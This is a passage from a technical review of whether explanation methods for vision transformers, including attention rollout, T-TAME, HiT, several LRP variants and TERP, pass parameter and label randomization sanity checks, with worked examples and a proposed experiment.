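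Resetting the head replaces w with a random vector but leaves every uⱼ unchanged. A patch with a very large contribution will often get an extreme score from the random head too, which may explain the gap between the Pearson and rank correlations at that first step.

Both correlations were below 0.5 and then levelled off as more layers became random. Randomizing the head may have already removed all the similarity that came from the weights, or some similarity may have remained that came from the image or the architecture. Distinguishing these possibilities would require knowing the correlation expected by chance.

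The chance level isn't zero, because Jeanneret and colleagues take the absolute values of the correlations. HiT starts with 28 × 28 patches and averages neighbouring tokens twice, which leaves 7 × 7 = 49 tokens in the last blocks, where most of the evidence for the prediction arises. Two unrelated maps with 49 independent scores have an average absolute correlation of about 0.12. If neighbouring scores are so similar that a map has only about ten independent regions, the average is 0.27. The levelling off at 0.25 could therefore mean that either nothing or a good deal of the original map remains.

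Jeanneret and colleagues take the low similarity as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses. Random noise would also give a low similarity, so the check alone can't support this. The architecture supports it better, because the scores are an exact breakdown of the logit. But the method averages tokens, so it has to divide each score equally among the patches it came from, which blurs the location of the evidence.

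This argument doesn't apply to a standard ViT, where every block mixes information between patches. Separating the patches also lowers accuracy. The Base version of HiT classifies 75.0% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 81.1% for DeiT-Base.

The randomization check could easily have included a useful comparison with other methods, since Jeanneret and colleagues had already computed an adapted form of rollout and Grad-CAM on HiT for an insertion test. In that test, with a black starting image, HiT's own maps scored 0.57 on ImageNet, Grad-CAM 0.49 and rollout 0.40, where higher is better.

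### T-TAME

T-TAME adds a trained explainer to a frozen classifier. For ViT-B/16, the explainer takes the patch tokens from the last three blocks and puts them back on the 14 × 14 grid. It processes each block's tokens in a separate branch, and a fusion module merges the results into one map for each of the 1,000 classes. The convolutions in the branches and the fusion module have about 4.1 million weights.

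Training changes only the explainer's weights. The map for the predicted class masks the image, and one term in the loss favors maps that let the classifier make the same prediction from what remains. A second term keeps the maps small and smooth.

In their first check, Ntrougkas and colleagues randomized the classifier from the output to the input. They report major shifts in the highlighted regions after randomizing the logit layer and again after randomizing the fifth encoder layer. Once the whole classifier was randomized, the map had little in common with the original.

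The shift after the first reset is puzzling because the explainer uses only patch tokens, which the classifier computes before its head. For a fixed class, a new head therefore leaves the map unchanged, as with raw attention. But a random head will usually predict a different class, and T-TAME has a separate map for every class, so the pictures most likely switch from one class's map to another's. If so, that step shows that the maps differ between classes, but not that they depend on the head.

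The second check resets the explainer, first the fusion module and then the branches. The map changed considerably, then resembled a random heatmap. T-TAME's maps therefore depend at least partly on its training.

### Why a trained explainer needs two tests

An explainer with its own weights can fail either check while passing the other. If it learned to highlight the centre of every image, because photographers tend to put objects there, resetting the classifier would leave the map unchanged, but resetting the explainer would destroy it. If the map showed only the length of each patch token, resetting the classifier would change it, but resetting the explainer would not.

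The explainer could pass both tests by learning to find dogs from the classifier's features, whether or not the classifier relies on the dog for its prediction. The map would change in both tests because a random classifier would supply useless features and a random explainer couldn't interpret the features it received.

The classifier test is also easy to pass, because a reset gives the explainer inputs unlike any in its training data, and most trained networks would produce a different output for such inputs. A stricter test would train a new explainer for the random classifier and compare its maps with the original explainer's. Another would keep the trained blocks, add a head that classifies the habitat instead of the bird, and train a new explainer for that head. If the new explainer's maps still highlighted the bird when the habitat head relied on the background, they would not explain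 that head's predictions.

### Why a changed picture is weak evidence

A ViT with freshly initialized weights often has nearly uniform attention, as the earlier calculation showed. A nearly uniform map looks different from any trained map with clear highlights, even if those highlights were in the wrong place. The change after randomization may therefore show only that the map has lost contrast.

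For example, suppose four patches have trained attention weights of 0.70, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.03, and a reset moves each of them 90% of the way to the average of 0.25. The new weights are 0.295, 0.245, 0.232 and 0.228. On a fixed colour scale, the map changes from one bright spot to an almost even surface. The patches keep the same ranking, however, so the rank correlation is 1.

A method could even pass a randomization check judged by eye if the weights had no effect on where its highlights appeared. For example, a map could show the edges in an image, with brightness equal to the model's confidence in its prediction. For a trained model that is 90% confident, the map would show a clear outline of a bird. A random model with 1,000 classes might be only about 0.1% confident, so the outline would disappear.

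Rescaling can hide a loss of contrast. T-TAME applies min–max scaling to each finished map, so the random heatmap in its second check may have been nearly flat before scaling.

A single example can also miss a problem that affects only some images. If a method's maps kept their structure for 30% of images, a check on one randomly chosen image would miss the problem 70% of the time, while a check on ten would miss it about 3% of the time. Enough data was available for larger checks. Ntrougkas and colleagues used 2,000 images to compare T-TAME with other methods in masking tests, and Liao and colleagues used 39,488 to test how well DAAM locates objects with DeiT-small.

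### Few papers report a failure

All three methods passed their own checks, but they were almost certain to. DAAM and HiT multiply learned quantities by other learned quantities, and T-TAME adds a trained network, so randomization would almost inevitably cause some visible change. Similarly, all ten methods passed when Hedström and colleagues counted any change as a pass. Researchers also have little reason to publish a method that fails its own check, so the published passes can't be used to estimate how often new methods fail.

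*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* argues that maps change less while the lower layers are still trained. Randomizing from the top down therefore makes the check harder to pass, so the order doesn't explain why the new methods pass. The order is more of a problem for comparing methods, which these checks don't do.

Ntrougkas and colleagues left out the rival methods because earlier papers had reported that those methods pass the check. But at least four of the six papers they cite were published before the ViT was introduced, so those papers can't include tests on ViTs.

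*Playing the Network Backward* is an exception on both counts because it includes other methods and reports a failure of its own. The LRP maps that still resembled the originals after full randomization came from the basic version of its own method, which kept the highest rank correlation of any method compared on ViT-B/16. The versions tuned to locate objects changed slightly more than the basic one on all three networks tested, two of them convolutional. The failure also helped the paper's argument for comparing calculations instead of heatmaps.

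Angelakis also tested a new method alongside others and reported a chance level for the top-10% overlap. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* has no new explanation method to promote, but its randomization test used the dataset where explanations had scored best, so the conditions were still favourable.

Some papers with broad comparisons include no randomization check. *Explaining through Transformer Input Sampling* (Englebert, Stassin and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method that removes half of the patch tokens before the first block and measures the effect on the class score. The paper compares it with ten other methods, including rollout and both methods by Chefer and colleagues, on 5,000 ImageNet images. The tests cover insertion and deletion, object location, the concentration of the scores, and robustness to small changes in the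 image.

Robustness is no substitute for a randomization check, because a method that ignored the weights could do very well on it.

In that comparison, rollout's highest-scoring point fell inside the box around the object for only 12.7% of images on ViT-Base and 11.8% on DeiT-Base, against about 82% for the new method on both models. These figures exclude images in which the box covered more than half the area. Rollout's peaks were therefore usually in the background, and again only resetting the weights could show whether this was a result of training.

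## Does relevance propagation through a transformer depend on the learned weights?

The side-by-side tests left out relevance propagation (LRP). On convolutional networks, the maps from some versions of LRP barely changed when the upper layers were randomized, even though LRP's rules use the weights at every layer. A mathematical proof explains why. Whether this also happens in a ViT depends on the details of the rules, which differ between versions.

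### The basic rule

LRP starts with the score of the class to explain and passes it back towards the image, one layer at a time. The share that a unit receives is its relevance. In a linear layer, input j contributes zᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼaⱼ to output i, where a is the input's value and w the weight. If output i has relevance Rᵢ, input j receives

Rⱼ = sum over i of (zᵢⱼ / zᵢ) Rᵢ,

where zᵢ is the sum of all contributions to output i. The shares of each output add up to one, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. This property is called conservation. In practice, some relevance goes to bias terms and to a small constant ε that prevents division by zero.

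Take two inputs with values 2 and 1 and two hidden units:

unit 1 = 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4

unit 2 = 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5

If the class score is the sum of the two units, it is 9, and the units have relevance 4 and 5. The first input contributes half of unit 1 and 6/5 of unit 2, so it receives 2 + 6 = 8. The second receives 2 − 1 = 1. The inputs' relevances add up to 9, the class score.

Suppose we now replace the classifier head, so that the class score is three times unit 1 minus unit 2. The score is 7, the units have relevance 12 and −5, and the inputs receive 0 and 7. The ranking of the inputs has reversed although the first layer is unchanged, so in this small network the basic rule depends on the classifier head.

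### Conservation doesn't imply sensitivity to the weights

Conservation lets a user read each relevance score as part of the class score, but it doesn't show that the relevance scores depend on what the network has learned.

Suppose a method divides the class score equally among the 196 patches. For a score of 9.8, each patch gets 0.05. If the tester randomizes the network and the score falls to 1.96, each patch gets 0.01. Both maps add up to the class score, but dividing each map by its total gives the same picture for every network and image. The method could even satisfy conservation in every layer by dividing the relevance equally among that layer's inputs.

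The rank correlation is undefined for this map because all its scores are equal. A method that always gave the central patches twice as much relevance as the others would also satisfy conservation, and its normalized maps before and after any randomization would have a rank correlation of 1.

The reverse can happen too. The plain gradient changed substantially in the 2018 tests, but its scores don't add up to the class score.

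### What transformers add

The basic rule covers linear layers. A transformer also normalizes its tokens, multiplies attention weights by values, and computes those weights with a softmax.

Normalization causes trouble for the simplest method, which multiplies each input by its gradient. Doubling all the entries of a token hardly changes the normalized token, so the gradient in that direction is almost zero. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, show that the share of relevance that passes through is

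1 − Var / (Var + ε),

where Var is the variance of the entries and ε a small constant. With a variance of 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, only a millionth gets through. They solve this by treating the divisor as a constant while computing the explanation. The other transformer versions of LRP have similar rules for normalization, but they handle attention differently.

If the class token attends to a patch with weight 0.5 and the patch's value is 4, the product is 2. Applying the basic rule to each factor would assign relevance 2 to the attention weight and another 2 to the value, which doubles the total. Versions of LRP differ in how they correct this doubling and how they treat the attention weight's relevance.

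### Chefer and colleagues' 2020 method

Chefer and colleagues assign a relevance of 1 to the class being explained and 0 to all other classes. In linear layers, they keep only the contributions that are zero or positive. They therefore keep the contribution of a negative input with a negative weight, because the product is positive.

For products and residual connections, the method passes relevance to both inputs and then rescales the two totals to restore conservation. In the example above, the attention weight and the value would each get 1. The rescaling also prevents very large scores. For example, if a token entry of 100 receives an update of −99, the result is 1, and the basic rule would split a relevance of 1 into 100 and −99. After rescaling, the two parts are about 0.503 and 0.497.

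These relevance scores are only an intermediate step. The method then computes gradient-weighted rollout with the relevance scores in place of the attention weights.

The final map therefore doesn't divide up the class score, even though the relevance scores inside the method are conserved. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) describes the map as an approximation of the mean squared relevance.

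They also found the relevance rules numerically unstable in preliminary experiments and left them out of their comparison. One cause is that these rules pass relevance through the softmax unchanged, so an input of zero can receive relevance, and the next step then divides by almost zero. In a language model, using this softmax rule with otherwise stable rules produced scores around 10¹⁵, whereas AttnLRP's scores stayed between −4 and 4. The heatmaps made from the very large scores looked like noise. Noise usually does well in a randomization test, so these maps probably would too.

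### AttnLRP and the fixed-attention variant

AttnLRP gives half the relevance of each product to the attention weight and half to the value. It then passes the attention weights' share through the softmax to the queries and keys. If x holds the softmax's inputs, s its outputs and R the relevance of those outputs, input i receives

xᵢ (Rᵢ − sᵢ × sum of all R).

For inputs of 1 and 0, the softmax outputs are about 0.73 and 0.27. If these outputs have relevance 0.9 and 0.1, the inputs receive 0.17 and 0, and the remaining 0.83 goes to a bias term. Achtibat and colleagues justify this by pointing out that a softmax gives positive outputs even when all its inputs are zero, so part of each output doesn't come from the inputs.

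Ali and colleagues treat the attention weights as constants, so all the relevance goes through the values and none through the softmax. In the earlier example, the value would get 2 and the attention weight nothing. To implement this, a programmer blocks the gradient at the attention weights and the normalization divisors, then multiplies the input by its gradient.

This fixed-attention variant is often called CP-LRP, short for conservative propagation, but the name doesn't determine every rule. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations applied LRP rules only in the attention blocks and not in the MLPs. This changes the relevance scores, because an LRP rule passes relevance through a GELU unchanged, while multiplying the input by the gradient turns a relevance of 1 into about 1.29 when the GELU's input is 1.

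The following table shows which weights can affect each version's map, according to the formulas. It covers all 12 blocks and omits weights that don't affect the network's output, such as the key biases.

| Method | Classifier head | Values, output projections and MLPs | Queries and keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chefer and colleagues' 2020 method | Yes, through relevance and gradients | Yes | Yes |
| AttnLRP | Yes, through relevance | Yes | Yes, through the attention weights and the relevance passed through the softmax |
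| Fixed-attention variant | Yes, through relevance | Yes | Yes, but only through the attention weights |

The last entry holds because the queries and keys determine the attention weights that the fixed-attention variant treats as constants, even though the variant gives them no relevance of their own. If two patches have identical values and get attention 0.9 and 0.1, they receive 90% and 10% of the relevance passing through that attention head. With random queries and keys, the attention might be nearly even, and each patch would receive about half. A randomization test can detect this change, even though the method can't show what a particular query or key contributed.

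The choice of similarity score matters for these methods. Reversing the sign of the classifier head's weights and bias for the explained class reverses the sign of every score in an AttnLRP or fixed-attention map, but a comparison of absolute values would show no change. With Chefer and colleagues' method, the same reversal can highlight different patches, because the method keeps only positive products.

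Multiplying the classifier head's weights and biases by ten multiplies all the scores in an AttnLRP or fixed-attention map by ten, without changing their ranking. It can change the ranking in Chefer and colleagues' method and in gradient-weighted rollout.

### Why positive-only rules can lose the upper layers

In all three versions, the map can depend on the classifier head, but rules that keep only positive contributions give reason to doubt that it depends on the head much.

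In the small network, unit 2 received 6 from the first input and −1 from the second. A positive-only rule ignores the −1 and gives all of unit 2's relevance to the first input. With the original classifier head, the inputs therefore receive 7 and 2, instead of 8 and 1 under the basic rule. With the new head, only unit 1 contributes positively, so it receives the whole score of 7 and divides it equally between the inputs. The first input's share falls from 78% to 50%, compared with a fall from 89% to zero under the basic rule.

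The first input's share is at least 50% for any classifier head, because it gets half of unit 1's relevance and all of unit 2's. Adding a second layer with the same shares limits the first input's share to between 50% and 75%, and a third narrows the range to between 62.5% and 75%. Each further layer halves the width of the range, so after ten layers the classifier head can change the share by only about 0.1 percentage points. Rollout loses information in the same way, because it also takes weighted averages of averages.

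Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, proved a general version of this result. They write the backward pass as a product of matrices, one for each layer. If the matrices have no negative entries and approach a limit as the number of layers grows, the product converges to a matrix of rank one. The proof excludes limits in which a column is zero or two columns are orthogonal. A matrix of rank one has the form cγᵀ, so for any relevance vector v from the layers above, the result is

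cγᵀv = (γᵀv)c.

The upper layers determine only the number γᵀv, which scales the whole map and can reverse its sign but does not change the pattern c.

### Evidence from convolutional networks

Sixt and colleagues tested a small six-layer network, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on 200 images each. They injected pairs of random relevance vectors into an upper layer, propagated them down through the trained network and measured the cosine similarity of the results. If the upper layers matter, different vectors should lead to different results.

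For most methods, the results became nearly identical, with similarities of at least 0.99. In the small network, positive-only LRP had a median similarity above 0.999999. Unrelated maps can also have high cosine similarity if they are nearly flat, but two such maps with equal contrast would have to vary by no more than 0.1% of their mean to reach this value.

They also compared explanations for different classes without randomizing anything. On VGG-16, positive-only LRP produced almost the same map for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel" when given a photograph of a cat and a dog. Across the test images, the maps for the correct class and a random class had an SSIM close to 1 with the converging methods, and between 0.4 and 0.8 with the others. The methods fell into the same two groups when they randomized the network from the output down.

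In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, a group that includes developers of LRP replies that a method can fail a randomization test for reasons other than ignoring the parameters. This doesn't explain the result of the comparison between classes, because the network in that comparison kept all its trained weights.

Negative relevance can prevent convergence. The basic LRP rule didn't converge, and neither did DeepLIFT, a related method that lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues changed DeepLIFT to separate the two, it converged as the theory predicts. But a common LRP rule that weights positive contributions by 2 and negative ones by 1 converged despite including some negative relevance.

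Combinations of rules gave mixed results. One popular combination uses the basic rule for the last, fully connected layers and a converging rule for the convolutional layers. Its VGG-16 maps changed after randomization, but mainly in the strength of some regions. The details within each region stayed much the same.

The failures therefore affect particular rules, not LRP as a whole. Sarpong and Commey list failed sanity checks as a typical result of modifying backpropagation rules, with Guided Backpropagation as their example. This warning is useful, but too broad if applied to every version of LRP.

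Sixt and colleagues also found a bug in the 2018 code for Guided Backpropagation. The bug kept the maps identical when the cascade reached the early layers, so the published pictures overstate how much of the map survives randomization. In the corrected test, the Guided Backpropagation maps still did not depend on the last layer.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that maps from modified backpropagation show which information from the input the network uses, rather than how much each input matters. On this view, users who treat the maps as a ranking of importance misread them, and the method itself isn't flawed. But a map that is the same for "cat" and "dog" still doesn't explain why the network chose one over the other.

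### Does the proof apply to a ViT?

Sixt and colleagues wrote their proof for networks with ReLUs, whose outputs are never negative. The entries of a ViT's tokens can be negative, but that alone doesn't prevent convergence. Chefer and colleagues' linear rule selects contributions by the sign of the product of input and weight, so the shares it produces are never negative, as the proof requires.

The converging methods still converged on ResNet-50, which has residual connections, so these connections don't rule out convergence. However, in a ViT a token and its update can have opposite signs, such as 100 and −99. Chefer and colleagues' rescaling makes both relevance totals positive, but individual entries can still be negative. The same is true of their rule for multiplying attention weights by values. The convergence proof therefore doesn't cover their full backward pass.

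Attention also affects where convergence can happen, because the MLPs and projections in a ViT process each token separately, much as a 1 × 1 convolution processes each location separately. For such convolutions, Sixt and colleagues expect convergence only within each location. In a ViT, a positive-only rule could therefore fix how a token's relevance is divided among its 768 entries, but not the token's total relevance.

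Only attention passes relevance from one token to another. How a token's relevance is divided among the patches depends on which of the token's entries hold it. If the upper layers no longer influence which entries hold the relevance, they can't influence its division among the patches either. Convergence within tokens could therefore extend to the whole map, although how far this happens in a trained ViT is an empirical question.

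Chefer and colleagues' method is partly protected against this because it multiplies relevance by gradients, which would differ between classifier heads even if the relevance scores were the same. In that case, the method's dependence on the upper layers might come mostly from the gradients. Their 2021 method dropped the relevance scores and kept the gradients.

### AttnLRP moves partway towards the positive-only rule

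AttnLRP uses the basic rule for language models. On ViTs this gives noisy maps, so Achtibat and colleagues use the γ-rule for the patch embedding and for the linear layers outside attention. When an output is positive, this rule gives positive contributions extra weight:

share of input j = (zⱼ + γzⱼ⁺) / (sum of all z + γ × sum of all z⁺),

where z⁺ is z if it is positive and zero otherwise. For a negative output, the rule gives extra weight to the negative contributions. With γ = 0 it is the basic rule, and as γ grows it approaches the positive-only rule.

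The chosen values of γ, 0.05 for linear layers and 0.25 for the patch embedding, have little effect on some outputs and a large effect on others. The table shows the shares for two examples.

| Contributions | γ = 0 | γ = 0.05 | γ = 0.25 | Positive-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and −1 | 1.20 and −0.20 | 1.19 and −0.19 | 1.15 and −0.15 | 1 and 0 |
| 10 and −9 | 10 and −9 | 7 and −6 | 3.6 and −2.6 | 1 and 0 |

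The proof doesn't apply to AttnLRP with these settings because negative shares remain. AttnLRP might still not depend strongly on the upper layers, since other rules with negative shares converged on convolutional networks.

The γ-rule also accounts for most of AttnLRP's success on ViTs. Achtibat and colleagues removed pixels from 3,200 ImageNet photographs, starting with either the most or the least relevant ones, and measured the area between the two resulting class-score curves, where a larger area is better.

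| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP with the γ-rule | 6.19 | 7.17 |
| Fixed attention with the γ-rule | 6.06 | 6.97 |
| Fixed attention with the basic rule | 2.53 | 4.96 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 2.60 | 2.86 |
| Attention rollout | 1.31 | 1.41 |

On ViT-B/16, adding the γ-rule to the fixed-attention variant raised the area by 3.53, while AttnLRP's treatment of attention added only 0.13. The γ-rule thus improved the maps most, but it also moves the rules towards convergence. Achtibat and colleagues chose the rules and γ values using the same kind of pixel-removal test. Losing sensitivity to the weights wouldn't lower the score on such a test if the maps still highlighted important pixels in a trained network.

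Repeating Sixt and colleagues' measurement for several values of γ would show how much sensitivity is lost at each value. The test requires no retraining or random weights. A tester would inject random relevance vectors into the class token after the last block, propagate them to the patches, and check how similar the resulting maps are.

### What HiLRP measured

*HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) extends relevance propagation to ViTs that merge patches or restrict attention to local windows. In their comparison, AttnLRP's softmax rule retained 0.29 of the original relevance and fixed attention retained 0.82. They therefore chose fixed attention for HiLRP, although AttnLRP's rule located objects better on ViT-B.

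These figures measure conservation of relevance, not sensitivity to the weights. The 0.29 reflects the relevance that AttnLRP, the version that propagates relevance to the queries and keys, assigns to bias terms by design. The equal-division method would score 1, which is perfect conservation.

The same study found that maps can look convincing even when conservation fails badly. The researchers applied AttnLRP to five ViTs containing patch-merging and other special layers that the method has no rules for. The relevance at the input summed to zero on four of them and to about three times the class score on the fifth, Swin-B. Yet the highest-scoring point fell inside the object in 80% to 98% of the images. With HiLRP, the input relevance summed to 0.13 to 0.77 times the class score.

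Another reason object location is weak evidence here is that most of the photographs show large objects near the centre. A fixed bright spot in the middle, which is the same whatever the image or network, beat every method on two other measures of location.

HiLRP uses γ = 0.25 throughout most of the network, five times AttnLRP's value for linear layers. Its formula also differs in that it amplifies positive weights instead of positive contributions. In a ViT, a positive weight can multiply a negative input, so HiLRP can still produce negative shares when γ is very large. The proof for positive-only rules therefore doesn't establish whether HiLRP's maps converge.

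Nishankar and colleagues ran a parameter randomization test and report that HiLRP's maps depend on the learned weights and not on the architecture alone. The main text gives no similarity scores and leaves the details to the supplement, so it doesn't show whether the maps changed completely or only slightly.

### Direct tests on ViTs

There seem to be no published randomization results for AttnLRP or Chefer and colleagues' 2020 method on a ViT. The closest evidence is in *Playing the Network Backward*, where maps from the basic version of LRP still resembled the originals after ViT-B/16 was fully randomized. Because no learned weights remained, the similarity can't be due to the maps converging towards a pattern set by trained lower layers.

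One possible cause is that LRP's last step multiplies by the pixel values, which can preserve some of the image's shape, as it did with Integrated Gradients. AttnLRP and HiLRP also multiply by the pixel values to produce their pixel maps, so the same could happen with them. Chefer and colleagues' method builds its map from attention matrices and doesn't multiply by pixel values. A tester could separate this effect from the rest of the backward pass by comparing both the finished pixel maps and the relevance of whole patches after the patch embedding.

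The evidence that maps from AttnLRP and from Chefer and colleagues' method depend on the learned weights comes from the methods' formulas. The main reason to doubt that this dependence is strong comes from convolutional networks.

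## Do the explanations change when the training labels are scrambled?

In the label randomization test, the second network is also trained, but its weights encode memorized scrambled labels, so a map can pass the parameter randomization test and completely fail this one. Suppose a hospital downloads a pretrained ViT, freezes its weights and trains only a new classifier head on its own scans. Randomizing the attention blocks would change the raw attention maps, but scrambling the hospital's labels would not, because the labels affect only the head.

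The result depends on which weights learned from the labels, and that differs between the three usual ways of training a ViT.

### Training only the classifier head

Call everything before the head the backbone, with weights θ. If h(x; θ) is the class token's final vector for image x, the two networks compute their class scores as

true labels: w_true · h(x; θ)

scrambled labels: w_scrambled · h(x; θ)

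The attention matrices depend only on x and θ, which are the same in both networks. Raw attention and rollout are therefore identical for every image, with a rank correlation and a top-10% overlap of 1. Running this experiment is useful only for checking the code.

Gradient-weighted maps and relevance maps also depend on the head, so they can differ between the two networks. Both networks still use the same attention weights and values, so how much the maps differ has to be measured.

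A deletion test in *LeGrad* gives some indication. It compares ViT-B/16's maps for the predicted class with its maps for the correct class, which use different head weights on the same backbone. The test removes the lowest-scoring pixels first, and a higher test score is better.

| Method | Predicted class | Correct class |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 45.55 | 45.55 |
| Attention rollout | 53.10 | 53.10 |
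| Partial LRP | 50.28 | 50.29 |
| Chefer and colleagues' 2020 method | 54.19 | 55.09 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 54.68 | 55.70 |
| LeGrad | 54.72 | 56.43 |

Raw attention and rollout score the same for the predicted and correct classes because neither method depends on the class. The last three methods gain between 0.9 and 1.7 points. These gains are small partly because the predicted class is usually the correct one, which makes the two maps identical. The score for partial LRP, an early form of relevance propagation for transformers, hardly changes, although different maps can have similar average scores.

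A linear head may also be unable to memorize the scrambled labels. With 768 inputs and a bias, it can almost certainly fit random two-class labels for 1,000 images. The chance of fitting every label drops to one in two at about 1,540 images and is close to zero far above that. On a large dataset, the head would fall well short of the 95% training accuracy that Adebayo and colleagues required. Testing maps from such a head would be closer to a parameter randomization test, because the head would have learned very little.

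*Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers* (2025) comes close to this design. It trains linear classifiers on the frozen layers of three sizes of ViT, once with true labels and once with permuted ones. With permuted labels, test accuracy was between 0.02% and 0.20%, where chance is 0.1%. This was a check on the classifiers, not on explanation maps. Computing gradient-weighted maps with both sets of classifiers would have made it a label randomization test, if the classifiers had memorized the permuted labels.

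### Backbones trained without labels

In the hospital example, the backbone may have learned from another dataset's labels, such as ImageNet's categories. Those labels would then have shaped its attention, even though the hospital's labels did not. A self-supervised backbone learns without labels, for instance by matching two crops of the same photograph, so if it stays frozen, no labels have influenced its attention.

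Such attention maps can still outline objects neatly, because separating objects from their background may help with the self-supervised task. But the map is the same for any head trained on that backbone, so it cannot by itself explain a decision that depends on labels. A highlighted face shows where the class token collected information, but not which part of that information the head used.

### Fine-tuning the whole model

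When training also updates the backbone, the labels can influence attention. However, the networks trained on true and scrambled labels start from the same pretrained weights. If fine-tuning changes these weights only slightly in both networks, both attention maps stay close to the pretrained map and therefore to each other. A high correlation between them might only mean that fine-tuning hardly changed the attention.

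Comparing the maps from both fine-tuned networks with the pretrained model's map shows how much fine-tuning changed them. Suppose the maps from the network trained on true labels and the one trained on scrambled labels have a rank correlation of 0.9. If each also has a correlation of 0.95 with the pretrained map, fine-tuning changed the maps very little with either set of labels. If each has a correlation of only 0.5 with the pretrained map, fine-tuning changed the maps a lot, but in much the same way for true and scrambled labels. For example, both networks may have adapted to X-rays after pretraining on photographs, which doesn't require correct labels.

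The length of training can distort the comparison too. Memorizing random labels usually takes more updates than learning real ones, so the scrambled network's attention may change more simply because it trained longer. Training another network on the true labels for the same number of updates would show whether this is the case.

### Training from scratch

Training both networks from random weights, as in the 2018 design, means that pretrained attention can't make their maps similar and that every weight is learned from the labels under test.

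This test is difficult to apply to ViTs because they need a lot of data when trained from scratch. On a small dataset, the network trained on true labels might learn little that generalizes. The test would then compare two networks that have both mostly memorized their training images.

The test is harder to run on a large dataset. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. A random label carries about 10 bits of information, so memorizing all of them means storing roughly 13 million bits. ViT-Base has 86 million weights, which is probably enough capacity. The bigger obstacles are training time and the random crops and blended images that ViT training commonly uses to discourage memorization. The tester would probably have to turn off cropping and blending for both networks, which would make the network trained on true labels less accurate than a normal ViT.

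### The TERP study

*Thermodynamics-inspired explanations of artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Tiwary, preprint 2022, revised and published 2024) seems to contain the only published label randomization test of an explanation method on a ViT. Their method, TERP, treats the model as a black box. It replaces randomly chosen patches with their average colour, records how the predicted probability changes, and fits a linear model to the results. It then picks a small number of patches, balancing the linear model's accuracy against the number of patches a person would have to consider.

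Mehdi and Tiwary fine-tuned a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, to recognize 40 attributes in photographs of celebrities. They trained it on half of the 202,599 images in the CelebA dataset. They ran the randomization tests on a single photograph, for which the model predicted "Eyeglasses" with a probability of 0.998. TERP explained this prediction with three of the photograph's 196 patches.

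For the parameter test, Mehdi and Tiwary randomized blocks 11 to 9 and then blocks 11 to 3. The software library they used counts blocks from zero, so block 11 is the last one, and even the second version left the first three blocks and the patch embedding trained. For the label test, they trained a new ViT on randomized labels. The explanations looked different in all three cases, and they conclude that TERP passes both tests. They show the explanations side by side, but the main text gives no similarity score.

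A change in the selected patches is weak evidence here. Two random sets of three patches share no patches about 95% of the time, so any instability in TERP could produce a completely different explanation. TERP also draws its altered images at random. Running it twice on the intact model would have shown how much the selection varies by chance.

It is also unclear whether the network trained on scrambled labels memorized them. The main text doesn't report its training accuracy and leaves its training details to the supplement. Mehdi and Tiwary trained the original ViT until its validation score had not improved for five epochs, then kept the version with the best score. Under the same rule, training on scrambled labels would probably stop early, because nothing the network could learn from them would improve its validation score. The network might then give every face about the same probability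 of wearing glasses, roughly the share of faces with glasses in the training data. In that case, TERP would have only tiny fluctuations in that probability to explain, and its choice of patches would be close to arbitrary.

Mehdi and Tiwary also compared TERP with a saliency map, which shows the absolute gradient of the class probability with respect to each pixel. The map highlighted many pixels unrelated to the glasses, which they count as a limitation. They show the map only for the intact model, so the comparison doesn't show which method responds more to scrambled labels. They cite the 2018 paper for the view that saliency maps pick up edges and changes in colour instead of learned relationships. But the plain gradient was one of the methods that passed both tests in that paper.

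TERP doesn't use attention weights, gradients or relevance, so its result provides no evidence on how attention maps or relevance maps respond to scrambled labels.

### Label tests on other networks

No one seems to have published label randomization results for rollout, gradient-weighted attention or relevance propagation on a ViT. Ntrougkas and colleagues describe randomizing the labels as one way to check an explanation method, but both of their own checks randomize weights.

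*Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions* (2023) and *Deep Integrated Explanations* (2023) each introduce a method for convolutional networks and ViTs that averages gradients over interpolated versions of the image and of the network's internal representations. Both papers evaluate their methods on ViT-Base and ViT-Small, but run the main label-randomization test only on VGG-19, a convolutional network. They trained it past 95% accuracy on permuted labels, compared 50,000 pairs of ImageNet maps, and found very low rank correlations.

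This makes a label test at ImageNet scale look feasible, at least for a convolutional network. The results don't carry over to ViTs, where the methods use attention matrices instead of convolutional feature maps. Neither paper compares two VGG-19 networks trained on the true labels with different seeds, so the low correlations might partly reflect ordinary differences between training runs.

Researchers also use the test outside image classification. *Benchmarking explanation methods for mental state decoding with deep learning models* applies it to brain scans. *Time to Focus* (2022) applies it to a range of methods on time series and finds that the rank correlations are mostly low. The plain gradient and KernelSHAP had two of the three lowest. KernelSHAP estimates its scores from random samples, so sampling noise may account for part of its apparent sensitivity to the labels.

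### An experiment to fill the gap

A useful experiment would cover a frozen pretrained backbone, a fine-tuned one, and a model trained from scratch. A tester could use the same pretrained ViT-B/16 for the first two and repeat both with a self-supervised backbone. A smaller ViT would make training from scratch practical.

The networks trained on scrambled labels should reach at least 95% training accuracy and chance accuracy on test images. The frozen version needs a small training set for this, such as 1,000 images in two classes. The networks trained on true labels should reach the same training accuracy and do well on test images, since otherwise there is little learned structure to compare.

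The tester would then compute raw attention, rollout, gradient-weighted attention in the last block, gradient-weighted rollout and at least one version of relevance propagation. It would also be useful to include an edge detector as an example of complete failure. Each photograph should contain several objects, as in Yona and Greenfeld's experiment.

The most important control is a comparison between networks trained on the true labels with different seeds. Three networks with true labels and three with scrambled labels, each using a different permutation, would allow the following comparisons:

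| Maps compared | What the similarity shows |
|---|---|
| True labels and true labels, different seeds | How well maps agree when only the training run differs |
| True labels and scrambled labels | The result of the test |
| Scrambled labels and scrambled labels, different permutations | Whether memorizing networks share a pattern |
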